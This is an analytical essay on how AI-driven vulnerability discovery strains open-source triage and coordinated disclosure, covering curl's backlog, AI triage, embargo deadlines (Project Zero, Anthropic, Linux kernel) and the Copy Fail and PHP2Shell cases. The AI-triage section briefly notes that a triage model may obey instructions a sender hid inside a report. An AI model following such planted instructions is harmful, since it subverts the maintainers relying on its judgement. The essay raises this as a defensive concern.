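She can comfortably handle ten reports a week. If thirty arrive, she finishes about 13 and the other 17 wait. After ten weeks at that rate, the backlog is about 167 reports. If she takes them in order, a new report then waits 88 days before she opens it. A finder with a 90-day disclosure deadline would publish two days later.

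The filter in the table takes 12 minutes of her time per report, or six hours a week for 30 reports. If it removes half of them, the other 15 still need 45 hours, for a total of 51. This is a large improvement, but the backlog keeps growing. To fit the work into 40 hours, the filter has to remove 19 of the 30. At curl's confirmation rate of about 15%, only four or five of the 30 would be real vulnerabilities, so the filter could remove 19 without discarding a real one. But a filter that discards one real vulnerability in ten would lose about 23 a year.

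The four or five vulnerabilities that remain each week then need fixes. If each takes a working day, fixing them takes another 36 hours a week, and filtering can't reduce that time without leaving flaws unfixed.

Faghani also models how a team's judgement suffers under pressure. Let L be the load, meaning arrivals divided by triage capacity. While L is no higher than 1, triage quality Q is 1. Above that,

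Q = 1 / (1 + γ(L − 1))

where γ sets how badly overload affects the team. Thirty reports without a filter give a load of 90/40, or 2.25, and if γ is 1, quality falls to 0.44. The model divides the exposure from each unfixed flaw by Q, so every flaw in the backlog counts for more than twice as much as before.

The value of γ is not based on any real team's records. The original model's load counts only the findings that need action, but a maintainer has to read every report, so this example counts them all. A team that receives many false reports would therefore be overloaded sooner than the original formula implies.

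### Demanding proof, money or a reputation

The simplest filter is to require a working test in every report. Several speakers at the forum asked for this. Stenberg points out in his guide for finders that without one, the maintainers have to write a test themselves to check the fix.

This rule would have stopped most of the slop of 2025, because the senders had no working demonstration, but it does much less about the reports of 2026. Anthropic's batch to curl came with tests, yet most of it described ordinary bugs, because a test can prove that a bug exists without proving that an attacker could gain from it. The rule also excludes some real flaws that a finder may recognise in the code but be unable to trigger, such as those that appear only on particular hardware or when two events occur within microseconds of each other.

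Ending rewards removes one motive for sending guesses. Curl's bounty money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies pay into and HackerOne runs. HackerOne (2026) paused the fund for new submissions on 27 March, saying that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. The fund had paid out more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The Node.js project, which makes software that runs JavaScript outside the browser, announced its own pause in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

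The Internet Bug Bounty already tried to reward projects for fixing flaws. It paid only after a project had fixed and published a flaw, with 80% of the reward going to the finder and 20% to the project. But a project earned nothing for the time it spent on false reports. When 5% of reports to curl were valid, the team had to reject 19 reports for every one that could bring in a payment.

Curl's record suggests that ending rewards does little to reduce the current volume of reports, which doubled after the project stopped paying for them. Many senders want recognition, believe they are helping, or work for a company that wants to show off its tool. Stenberg expected the change to drive away some skilled professionals too, and thought the project might have to accept that.

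A refundable deposit would discourage careless senders more directly. Stenberg considered one in 2025 but thought it hostile for a project that aims to be open, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money. It would also be strange to ask for a deposit from a volunteer who has found a serious flaw and could publish it for free, while a company with a large research budget would hardly notice the deposit.

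A project can also judge the sender. Node.js has set a requirement based on Signal, HackerOne's score for how a person's earlier reports turned out. HackerOne lowers a sender's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable, but Stenberg found this a weak threat because a new user can open another account. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reported from one of his talks that he had the same trouble with bans. Public shaming helped a little, and asking people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it.

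Any minimum reputation score high enough to stop fresh accounts also stops honest newcomers. Most reports to curl come from people who have never reported to the project before, and newcomers earned most of the credits in 2026's CVE records. It would make sense to use reputation to decide whose report to read first, but requiring a minimum score would turn away many of the people who now find real flaws.

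### Letting AI sort the reports first

Maintainers could have an AI system read reports first. HackerOne offers qualifying open-source projects a free service that includes AI-assisted triage. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a debate on the oss-security mailing list, a commenter writing from a company's sales address called AI filtering "both trivial and extremely effective" (ROI AI, 2026). Jacob Bachmeyer replied that a real flaw the filter wrongly rejects will stay unfixed, and that the model judging a report may be the same kind that invented it.

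Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA raised similar problems at the forum. Models can misclassify a finding, fail without warning, or follow instructions that a sender has hidden in the report. To partly correct inflated severity, Galinkin suggested having the model assess each element of a severity score against written criteria instead of asking it for a number.

MINT, a tool in development at the University of California, Irvine, gives the model a narrower job. The model checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist in the project, rates the report against the project's own security policy, and writes a summary for a maintainer, who makes the decision. The first check is easy to run and hard to get wrong, but it targets invented code, which had nearly disappeared from reports to curl by spring 2026. Telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug is harder, and for that the model needs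 a description of what the project promises to protect. O'Meara said that a written security policy reduces false positives when AI tools search for flaws, so writing one should help a project both before finders send reports and when it sorts them.

Human review limits the damage from a bad filter only if somebody also checks the reports the filter discards. In the invented example, spending half an hour on each of the 15 discarded reports would add seven and a half hours of work a week. Checking a random few would take less time and show how often the filter is wrong, but it would miss most of the real flaws among the discarded reports.

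Chris Nims of the bank Capital One proposed skipping much of the debate over whether attackers could use a flaw, because engineers there can spend longer on that question than they would need to fix the flaw. About 80% of the AI-written fixes Nims discussed needed no changes, although people still review them. This approach suits a company that runs its own code and can update it at any time. The image library's volunteers could fix every plausible bug too, but they would still have to tell the makers of hundreds of downstream products which fixes are urgent.

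### More hands, or a closed inbox

Paying people is the only remedy here that doesn't exclude any finders, and it also funds the work that remains after triage. In one of Faghani's simulations, flaws were discovered at eight times the normal rate. Doubling repair capacity left an average backlog of 0.33 flaws per system, compared with 0.88 for keeping the original capacity and improving the barriers between systems.

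Few of the companies that depend on curl have offered to pay. In 2025 Stenberg listed 47 car brands known to ship it, and none of their manufacturers or software suppliers was a sponsor or a customer. In 2026 he asked companies to buy support contracts so that the project could pay more developers, but said he expected no significant change. Sponsors would also fund famous projects first. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, suggested placing security experts inside foundations and open-source communities. These experts could help small projects that would never attract a sponsor, although each expert would have to learn the code of every project they served.

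Finders can help by supplying patches. Stenberg wants even imperfect ones, because a patch that gets 80% of the way to a fix still saves time and helps explain the flaw. Maintainers must still review each patch, and Williams warned that AI can identify a real vulnerability but recommend a weak fix. Patches also don't help with reports that turn out to be false.

Curl has also tried taking a break from vulnerability reports. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would handle none from 1 July until 3 August, except through its contracts with paying customers. In *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), he called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt relief and returned to features and reviews they had neglected. One report reached his private address, and he ignored it. No company bought a support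 contract to be covered during the break, so Stenberg (2026) concluded that commercial users were not worried.

The pause seems to have postponed the work without reducing it. Curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities after eight weeks of development. The next two releases, in September and October, fixed about 31 over sixteen weeks, nearly the same weekly rate. The project was also lucky with its timing. On 15 September it received Anthropic's report of the code-execution flaw, confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the finder had discovered the flaw on 2 July, the report would have waited a month. But without the rest, the maintainers might not have been able to respond so fast in September.

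Curl switched to public reports for its less serious flaws partly to get more help. Each report starts out labeled as unassessed, and anyone can argue about whether it describes a vulnerability and how serious it is. Stenberg admits that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw, but he hopes more people will share the work. In April, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, was considering a similar change. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that trying to handle so many reports in private was itself causing details to leak accidentally before a fix was ready.

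## Deciding how long a flaw stays secret

If a project handles a report in public, as Stanley was tempted to do, the flaw stops being secret the day the report arrives. Most finders set a later date for disclosure. The best date depends on how fast the vendor works once it has a deadline, and on how soon somebody else finds the same flaw.

### What a date changes

A vendor that expects a flaw to stay secret has little reason to fix it quickly. A deadline gives the vendor a reason to finish by the last day, but no earlier. If a fix takes two weeks, a vendor with 90 days can start on day 76 and still be on time, leaving its users at risk for two and a half months longer than necessary. With a 30-day limit, the same vendor has to start by day 16. With a seven-day limit, it cannot finish in time and may decide not to hurry.

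For the hospital with the flawed scan viewer, a shorter limit on secrecy leaves attackers less time to find the flaw on their own. But it also means more flaws become public before a fix exists, and attackers then no longer have to search for them. Engineers rushing to meet the limit may also test their fixes less.

Shorter limits therefore make sense only if vendors work faster under them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides the main economic evidence that disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner.

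A 2016 Shape of Code blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, reanalysed records from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had made available. In the raw data, vendors took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws than privately reported ones. This is likely because finders tend to report the worst flaws privately, and vendors fix the worst flaws first. The post then fitted a model that allowed for severity and concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to fix on average.

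Shape of Code seems to have reversed the direction of the effect in its own model. The model estimates the rate at which patches appear, and in the printed results private reporting raises that rate by about 35%, which means patches come sooner. Severity also raises the rate, which fits the idea that vendors patch serious flaws faster. The model explained little of the variation, so it is too weak to overturn the 2010 result, but it does show that the answer depends heavily on how the analyst adjusts for severity. The records are also more than twenty years old, and what vendors do after a flaw becomes public may be a poor guide to what they do when someone only threatens to publish.

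### Project Zero moves from 90 days towards 30

Project Zero is a Google team that searches widely used software for serious flaws. Its policy changes are the closest thing to a test of that threat. According to 9to5Google's *Google’s Project Zero giving companies more time to roll out patches* (2021), before 2021 the team published details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The team hoped vendors would release fixes early, leaving users the rest of the 90 days to install them. But Tim Willis of Project Zero wrote that "we didn't observe a significant shift in patch development timelines". Vendors also still worried that details would come out before most users had installed the patch.

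In 2021 Project Zero adopted a rule it called "90+30". If a vendor fixed a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix. If the vendor missed the deadline, Project Zero published at once, except that it allowed a 14-day grace period when the vendor expected to finish by day 104 (Willis, 2021). The team considered moving straight to 60+30 but thought it too abrupt. Under 90+30, users got the same 30 days whether the fix came on day 20 or day 85, so vendors had a reason to meet the deadline but little reason to finish well before it.

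By 2025 the team was working largely on chips and the driver software that operates them, and had noticed a delay that its deadline did not address. After a chip maker fixed a driver, phone makers could take a long time to put the fix into their products. Willis called this delay the "upstream patch gap". For the image library, the gap is the time between the volunteers' release and the viewer vendor's first update that contains it.

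In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial called Reporting Transparency to shorten this delay. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor or project, the product, the report date and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. The viewer's vendor could then see that the image library has a serious flaw, ask the volunteers about it and reserve engineers for the update. Google's Big Sleep, an AI project that finds vulnerabilities, joined the trial.

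Willis expected the notices to bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no downstream customers, but such vendors had become a minority of those Project Zero reported to. He also said the notices would not help attackers, because they contain nothing that would materially help anyone find the flaw. That was a fair assumption when searching a product took weeks, but knowing which product to scan is more useful to an attacker who can have an AI system scan all of it overnight.

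Project Zero kept the notices, and its current policy commits it to publishing the vendor, product and report date of every flaw soon after reporting it. Willis had said the team looked forward to sharing its findings from the trial, but neither the policy nor the post that explains it includes figures on whether the upstream delay became shorter.

On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero was replacing 90+30 with "Full X". The team now publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed. X starts at 90, then drops to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The table gives the day the details come out under each rule.

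| Rule | Fixed on day 20 | Fixed on day 50 | Fixed on day 85 | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90+30 (from 2021) | Day 50 | Day 80 | Day 115 | Day 90 |
| Full 90 (now) | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Full 60 (February 2027) | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60, before the fix | Day 60 |
| Full 30 (January 2028) | Day 30 | Day 30, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix | Day 30 |

For now, Project Zero keeps quickly fixed flaws secret for longer than before. Full 90 is essentially the rule that failed to speed vendors up in 2020, so any improvement will have to come from the later cuts.

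Silvanovich justifies the change by arguing that AI models help attackers find flaws faster and make it more likely that several parties will find the same one. The models also help attackers work out what a patch fixes, so quickly that she treats the time between patch and exploit as zero, an assumption she calls reasonable but imperfect. On that view, the 30 days after a fix only gave users a false sense of secrecy.

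The volume of flaws also favors a set disclosure date. Project Zero finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and its staff often had to write to a vendor several times to agree on whether a single flaw was fixed. With a set date, they don't need to agree on this, and both sides can automate the process. The team will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the date.

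Project Zero consulted the vendors to whom it reports the most flaws. Their main objection was that cutting the deadline immediately would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also said that a strict deadline would push their staff to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones reported by others, and that vendors who could not meet it might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing the cuts in over nearly 14 months.

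The schedule deals reasonably well with the main objection but hardly at all with the objection about priorities. Suppose a vendor has one free engineer, a Project Zero report due in 30 days and a worse flaw that a customer reported without a deadline. The vendor will probably fix the flaw Project Zero reported first, and shorter deadlines will make this happen more often. Silvanovich hopes that vendors will eventually fix every reported flaw quickly. In Faghani's queue model, they can do that only by adding capacity, because reordering the work does not shorten the queue.

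Project Zero also applies the same limit to flaws of every severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage an attack does but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. This is a good reason not to keep minor flaws secret for longer, but a vendor that cannot fix everything should still consider severity when deciding what to fix first. A single limit is less of a problem for Project Zero than for a finder that also reports minor bugs, because the team reports only flaws of substantial severity.

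Project Zero makes a few exceptions to its policy. It publishes after seven days if it finds that attackers are already using a flaw, and at once if someone else has made the details public. It may publish early if the vendor asks. It can also delay if publication would probably cause very large-scale harm that waiting would help prevent. It has made five such exceptions in 12 years, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws.

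### Anthropic shortens its deadline and OpenAI sets none

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for flaws rated high or critical and to 45 for all others. The new limits apply only to flaws Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027. If a maintainer does not answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

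Anthropic gives much the same reason as Project Zero. It based its 90-day limit on the assumptions that people write fixes at human speed and that others are unlikely to find the same flaw independently, but it now sees more rediscovery as models improve. It has not published a rediscovery rate, so outsiders cannot judge whether 30 or 60 days is closer to the right limit.

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether to withhold technical details once a patch is available. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days, down from 45, before publishing them in full, so that users have time to install the patch. Project Zero abandoned its own 30-day wait because it thinks attackers can get the details from the patch. Both could be partly right. Some attackers can analyse a patch, but others wait until someone publishes a working method, so the extra secrecy probably helps most against less skilled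 attackers.

Anthropic's new limits are also more flexible. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, which brings the limit to 44 days for a serious flaw. Anthropic will negotiate a disclosure date if the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or if fixing the flaw requires changing a technical standard. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is seven days, with seven more on request.

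When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. A maintainer who lowers a rating from high to medium gains 15 days, which gives maintainers a small incentive to rate flaws too low. Still, the rule is sensible because Claude has often rated flaws higher than the maintainers did.

The biggest exception is for findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say what deadline applies to them. By November, nearly two thirds of Anthropic's reports had skipped the outside firms' check, so the 30-day and 45-day limits could apply to well under half of what it reports.

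Anthropic's disclosure clock also starts only when it sends a report. If a confirmed flaw waits four months before Anthropic reports it, the flaw will have been secret for five months when a 30-day limit ends. If flaws are now rediscovered so often that 90 days is too long to give a maintainer, it is also too long for the finder to wait before reporting.

Anthropic has not always enforced the old limit either. Some of its reports of high- and critical-severity flaws remained unpublished after 90 days, and in November the company began telling those maintainers they had 30 more days. The earliest of these extensions ends in mid-December 2026. The old deadline put little pressure on those maintainers because nothing happened when it passed. Publishing on the new date would make the 2027 limits more believable, but it would also expose users of any software that still has no fix.

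In its 2025 policy, OpenAI does "not commit to strict publication timelines". It usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit permission. It may publish without permission if it has credible evidence of attacks, if it cannot reach the vendor, or if the vendor has not acted with appropriate diligence. It can also pass a flaw to a national response team or a government agency instead of publishing it.

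This suits the two volunteers, who might need four months for a difficult fix and would get that time as long as they kept working, but it also suits a slow company. "Appropriate diligence" sets no specific time limit, so the company cannot know when its time runs out, and OpenAI has to judge each case separately. Project Zero stopped negotiating case by case because it could no longer keep up.

### Two finders, one flaw

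The argument for all these cuts depends on the rate of parallel discovery, the chance that someone else independently finds the same flaw. At the earlier estimate of 5.7% a year, even a 90-day embargo would be fairly safe.

Maintainers in the oss-security discussion that Stanley had started described a very different situation in the spring of 2026. Clemens Lang, who works on encryption at the Linux company Red Hat, wrote on 29 April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo. The next day Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), replied that kernel developers were getting duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. A week later, Tarreau (2026) described in *Documentation* up to three reports of one kernel issue within two days.

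Douglas Bagnall of Samba, a project that lets other systems share files with Windows computers, gave the only figure for how often people report the same bug. He said that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. The false reports, by contrast, so far seemed to be "all invalid in their own ways". This suggests that the tools are finding the same real flaws and not merely repeating each other's mistakes.

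The commenter who posted from a company's sales address disagreed, having sent about a dozen flaws to one large project and heard of no duplicates. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that many projects no longer answer bad AI-written reports, so the lack of a reply proves little, and that he would rather trust people who manage the reports.

Bagnall did not say over what period the duplicates arrived. If a third of flaws get a second report within 90 days, the rate of rediscovery is about 0.45% a day, and if they get it within 30 days, about 1.35%. The older estimate is equivalent to 0.016% a day, so Samba's figure implies that rediscovery is roughly 30 to 80 times as fast. That figure is one maintainer's impression of one project, but even if it were badly off, rediscovery would still be far more common than before.

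These duplicates come from people who report what they find. Attackers may be fewer and may ignore flaws that are hard to use, so they may rediscover flaws at a lower rate, and theirs is the rate that matters to users. But they may also search harder for the few most valuable flaws. The rate will vary between projects. Many people scan Samba and the Linux kernel, while the image library may have only one person looking at it this year.

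### Should AI-found flaws have an embargo at all?

One argument for long embargoes is that downstream vendors need time to prepare their own updates. Bagnall wrote that it matters more now that everyone releases the patch at the same time, because language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch. A simultaneous release is possible only if the flaw stays secret until everyone is ready.

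Colleagues of Stanley also questioned whether AI-found flaws are so easy to find. One argued that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could repeat a discovery amounts to saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. Another responded to the fear that a model might learn an embargoed flaw from one user's prompts and reveal it to the next. He or she said new data takes about six months to reach these models, longer than the 90-day maximum embargo in Stanley's projects. Greg Dahlman made the same point about flaws reported to the private lists connected with oss-security, where the longest embargo is 14 days.

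A shorter embargo still allows time to prepare a joint release but gives others less time to find the same flaw. Project Zero and Anthropic have both settled on roughly this approach. It works if the people fixing the flaw can speed up. A large vendor can move engineers from other projects, but the two volunteers have no one else to call on, so a 30-day limit mainly means the public learns sooner that their fix is late.

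Others would drop embargoes on AI-found flaws. Bachmeyer argues that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a public language model as already public, because they do not know who else found it with the same tool and kept quiet. If someone else who found it is an attacker, the attack comes while the maintainers are "carefully maintaining an embargo", as Bachmeyer put it in an earlier message. Working in private is also slower. Stanley reported that his developers relied on AI services so much that they resisted being told not to use them on embargoed flaws. He also said that a public report would let far more people help.

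Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel, went further and wrote that "Embargoes now play against security". He thinks a model's strength hardly matters, because a determined attacker can find the same flaw by running a small model many times. This is a direct answer to the argument about cost. If he is right, an AI company cannot keep its discoveries private just by withholding its best model. Nobody in the discussion gave figures for the cost of these repeated runs.

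The kernel project has gone furthest in turning this into a rule. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed in May that any security bug found with ordinary AI tools should be public, and Tom's Hardware quotes him as writing that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret". Tarreau thought this "only 99.9% true". From using the tools himself, he had found that skill and luck both mattered, so he wanted to allow for a finder who had guided the model to something others would miss. But he also saw that most reporters wrongly believed their finding was exceptional.

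Linux 7.1 came with new documentation on security bugs, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page says anyone who used AI to find a bug should treat it as public, even if they have valid reasons to think otherwise, because several researchers often report such a bug on the same day. It also says the finder should not post the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, but should mention that it exists and let the maintainers ask for it privately.

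For other flaws, the Linux kernel developers prefer to release a fix as soon as it is ready. They may hold it back for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to allow for testing and large coordinated releases. This clock starts when the fix is ready, whereas Project Zero's and Anthropic's start when the flaw is reported, so a kernel flaw that takes two months to fix could stay secret for two months and a week.

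Withholding the reproducer brings the two sides closer. Bachmeyer's reply shows that even the commenter who called public reports careless accepted that developers could work on a change in public without disclosing the sensitive details. But withholding the reproducer offers less protection than it used to, because an AI system may be able to write its own from a public report that names a file and describes the fault.

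Tarreau releases fixes quietly, merging them quickly and leaving unnecessary details out of the change notes. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this also hides security fixes from the downstream teams that need them. Those teams don't have time to study every change in every project, he wrote, and they miss things when nobody warns them. In the image library's case, an attacker could use an AI system to read every change while the viewer's vendor overlooks the security fix.

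The kernel's approach suits a project with many developers who can merge a fix within days. If the image library adopted it, the flaw would be public on the day the report arrived, and the volunteers might not look at it until the weekend after next. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle listed several maintainers who seemed to share the kernel developers' view, including those of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, DNS servers that translate internet names into addresses. Like the kernel, these are well-known projects that receive a great many reports, and flaws in such projects are the least likely to stay secret. Bagnall suspected that different projects need different processes. Stanley ultimately kept embargoes, but only where necessary.

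LWN wrote in *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure* that coordinated disclosure may disappear, citing parallel discovery and the disclosure of a flaw called Copy Fail, which left vendors rushing to respond.

### When 30 days protects more people than 90

A simple model shows how much the choice depends on the rate of rediscovery. Suppose attackers find a secret flaw by day t with probability

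P(t) = 1 − exp(−ht)

where h is roughly the chance that they find it on any given day. A finder reports 100 flaws. With a 90-day limit, vendors fix 95 of them, each on day 60, and the other five become public without a fix. With a 30-day limit, vendors hurry and fix 70, each on day 20, and the other 30 become public without a fix. A flaw counts as exposed if attackers find it before the fix or if the finder publishes it unfixed.

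| Chance of discovery per day (h) | Limit | Found by attackers before the fix | Published unfixed | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 days | 5.5 | 5 | 10.5 |
| 0.1% | 30 days | 1.4 | 30 | 31.4 |
| 1% | 90 days | 42.9 | 5 | 47.9 |
| 1% | 30 days | 12.7 | 30 | 42.7 |

At the lower rate, the 30-day limit exposes three times as many flaws, nearly all of them because the finder published them. At the higher rate it exposes about five fewer. The two limits are equal where

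95 exp(−60h) = 70 exp(−20h)

which gives an h of about 0.76% a day. At that rate, attackers have about an even chance of finding a given flaw within 90 days. Samba's duplicates imply a rate somewhere between 0.45% and 1.35%, on either side of the crossover, so in this example the best available figure cannot say which limit is better.

The reversal depends mainly on the assumption that a shorter limit makes vendors faster, which in the example brings the average fix forward by 40 days. If vendors instead work at the same speed under either limit, 70 flaws have a fix on day 20 and another 25 get one between day 30 and day 90. The short limit's only effect is then to publish those 25 before their fixes are ready, so it is worse at every rate of discovery. This is why the doubts about the 2010 evidence and Project Zero's failure to speed up vendors in 2020 matter.

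The 70 fixes are also an assumption, and probably an optimistic one for volunteers, since only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November were known to be patched. If better tools let vendors fix 85 flaws instead of 70 by day 20, the crossover falls from 0.76% a day to 0.28%, which makes the case for the short limit much stronger. A finder that sends tested patches can therefore justify a short deadline better than one that only announces the deadline.

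The example assumes that publishing an unfixed flaw is as harmful as one attacker finding it in secret. After publication, every attacker can learn of the flaw, but so can the hospital, which can then switch the viewer off. If publication is half as harmful as secret discovery, the crossover falls to about 0.33% a day. If it is twice as harmful, the 90-day limit is better at every rate.

The example also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If attackers instead find half of the flaws at 2% a day and never find the other half, the average rate is still 1%, but the 90-day limit now exposes fewer flaws than the 30-day limit (38.2 versus 41.5). A finder that could tell the two groups apart could reduce the number exposed to 29 by giving the easy flaws 30 days and the hard ones 90. It could roughly estimate how easy a flaw is to find by checking whether a cheap, public model finds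 it in repeated runs. Neither Project Zero nor Anthropic sets its deadlines this way.

Without an embargo, all 100 flaws would be public before they were fixed, so the case for having none depends on how long the exposure lasts. If attackers find flaws at a rate of 1% a day, a flaw kept secret until a fix on day 60 is known to attackers but unfixed for an average of 14.9 days. If the flaw is instead reported publicly and fixed after three days, users are exposed for three days, although to far more attackers. At a rate of 0.1% a day, the private fix on day 60 leaves an average of only 1.8 days of exposure. A private fix on day 20 leaves 1.9 days even at the 1% rate. By this measure, working in public helps when a private fix would be slow and the flaw is easy to find. It does little for a project that can already fix its flaws in private within three weeks.

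## Coordinating everyone who ships the same code

Even if the image library's volunteers finish a fix in three weeks, the hospital isn't protected until the viewer's vendor builds an update from it. The browser company and several hundred other vendors must build their own updates, each at its own speed. The first vendor to release the fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw in every product that still lacks the fix.

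A fix to PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, may have to go through several other groups before it reaches users. Volker Dusch, who works on security for the PHP Foundation, explained to Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that the PHP project ships only source code. Linux distributions such as Debian and Red Hat have to package a fix before most people can install it. The official Docker images, ready-made bundles of software, also have to include it, and so do the images other people built on those.

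If all these parties release on the same day, nobody's users are exposed by somebody else's update. But they can prepare only if they know about the flaw, and each one that knows may leak it. Suppose each organisation has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking on any given day. If N organisations know for T days, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^(N × T)

If each organisation told about an unpublished flaw has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it each day, the chance of at least one leak is 13% when ten organisations know for 14 days and 75% when a hundred do. It falls to 34% if ten of the hundred know for the full 14 days and the other 90 know only for the last three. The 0.1% rate is invented, but the calculation supports giving early notice only to the organisations that need the most time.

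### Who tells the vendors

When a flaw affects many unrelated vendors, CERT/CC can work out who ships the code and set one publication date for all of them. It can miss a vendor, since many products do not come with a list of the libraries they contain.

Linux distributions share a private mailing list, linux-distros. A finder who writes to the list proposes a publication date no more than 14 days away, and the members use the time to prepare packages. The short limit reduces the risk of a leak, but it means a finder should normally write only when a fix exists or is nearly ready.

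The Linux kernel's security team merges its fixes like any other change, without announcing them as security fixes. Kernel developers have long argued that almost any kernel bug might have security consequences, so users should install every stable update instead of only those with a warning. The team also does not pass reports on to linux-distros. In its documentation, the team has for years left that to the finder and advised waiting until the maintainers have accepted a fix. A finder who does not know this could easily assume that the distributions hear about a flaw when the kernel team does.

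### Six events and the order they happen in

In 2021, Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring of CERT/CC published a model for judging how well a disclosure went. It tracks six events: the vendor learns of the flaw (V), a fix is ready (F), users install the fix (D, for deployed), the public learns of the flaw (P), an exploit becomes public (X), and someone sees attacks (A).

A vendor must know about a flaw before it can fix it, and users can install a fix only once it exists, so vendor awareness (V), fix readiness (F) and fix deployment (D) always happen in that order. The model also assumes that a public exploit immediately makes the public aware of the flaw, and that public awareness immediately alerts the vendor. Under these rules, the six events can happen in 70 orders.

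Householder and Spring want each of V, F and D to come before each of P, X and A, which gives nine preferences. They also want the public to know about the flaw before an exploit is published or attacks begin, and an exploit to be published before attacks begin, which gives three more. Only one of the 70 orders (V, F, D, P, X, A) meets all twelve.

When several vendors ship the same code, P, X and A happen once for everybody, but each vendor has its own V, F and D. Suppose the two volunteers finish a fix on day 20 and publish it on day 30. They tell the browser company in advance but do not know that the hospital's viewer contains their code.

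| Event | Browser | Hospital's viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor aware | Day 20 | Day 30, from the publication |
| Fix ready | Day 28 | Day 45 |
| Public aware | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Fix installed | Day 31 | Day 60 |
| Exploit public | Day 33 | Day 33 |
| Attacks seen | Day 34 | Day 34 |
| Preferences met | 11 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The browser meets every preference but one, because its users install the fix a day after publication instead of before. The hospital runs a flawed viewer for 26 days while attacks are under way. The disclosure would seem to have gone well if judged only by the volunteers' own record.

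Counting all twelve preferences equally is crude, because the hospital cares far more about having the fix before attacks begin than about whether an exploit is public first. Thousands of organisations also install the fix separately, so installation doesn't happen at a single moment. The model is most useful for finding which vendor fell behind, and at which step.

### Copy Fail: a fix that did not reach the distributions

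Kernel developers merged the fix for Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, on 1 April 2026. A working exploit came out on 29 April, when major distributions still had no fix ready. In the model this is a good result, because the kernel project had its fix 28 days before the exploit. But most people who run Linux get their kernel from a distribution, so the exploit was public before a fix reached them.

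This can happen without anybody breaking a rule. A finder who publishes 28 days after a fix has waited almost the 30 days that Project Zero used to allow. The kernel developers had fixed the flaw, and their practice is not to announce such fixes. Yves-Alexis Perez gave the distributors' side, objecting that downstream teams easily miss fixes merged quietly.

Distributions often ship older versions of the kernel, so they may have to adapt a fix before they can test and release it. Their own mailing list, linux-distros, allows embargoes of at most two weeks for such work. Since 28 days is twice that limit, lack of time was not the main problem.

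Someone could have discovered the gap on almost any day in April by spending a few minutes per distribution checking whether the main distributions' current kernels contained the fix. The obvious time to check is just before publishing an exploit. But the kernel team's process ends when the fix is merged, and linux-distros handles only what people send to it, so the check happens only if the finder thinks to do it.

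### PHP2Shell: two years, ten weeks and one bad day

PHP's developers tried to coordinate everyone who ships the code in response to two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use either one to run code on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the flaws to 2024, when the security firm Quarkslab did PHP's first external audit in years. While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of a deeper problem in how PHP handles running out of memory. Nobody had a working attack. Each fix the security team considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and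 restarted for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure" and blames both the team's decision-making process and its lack of people.

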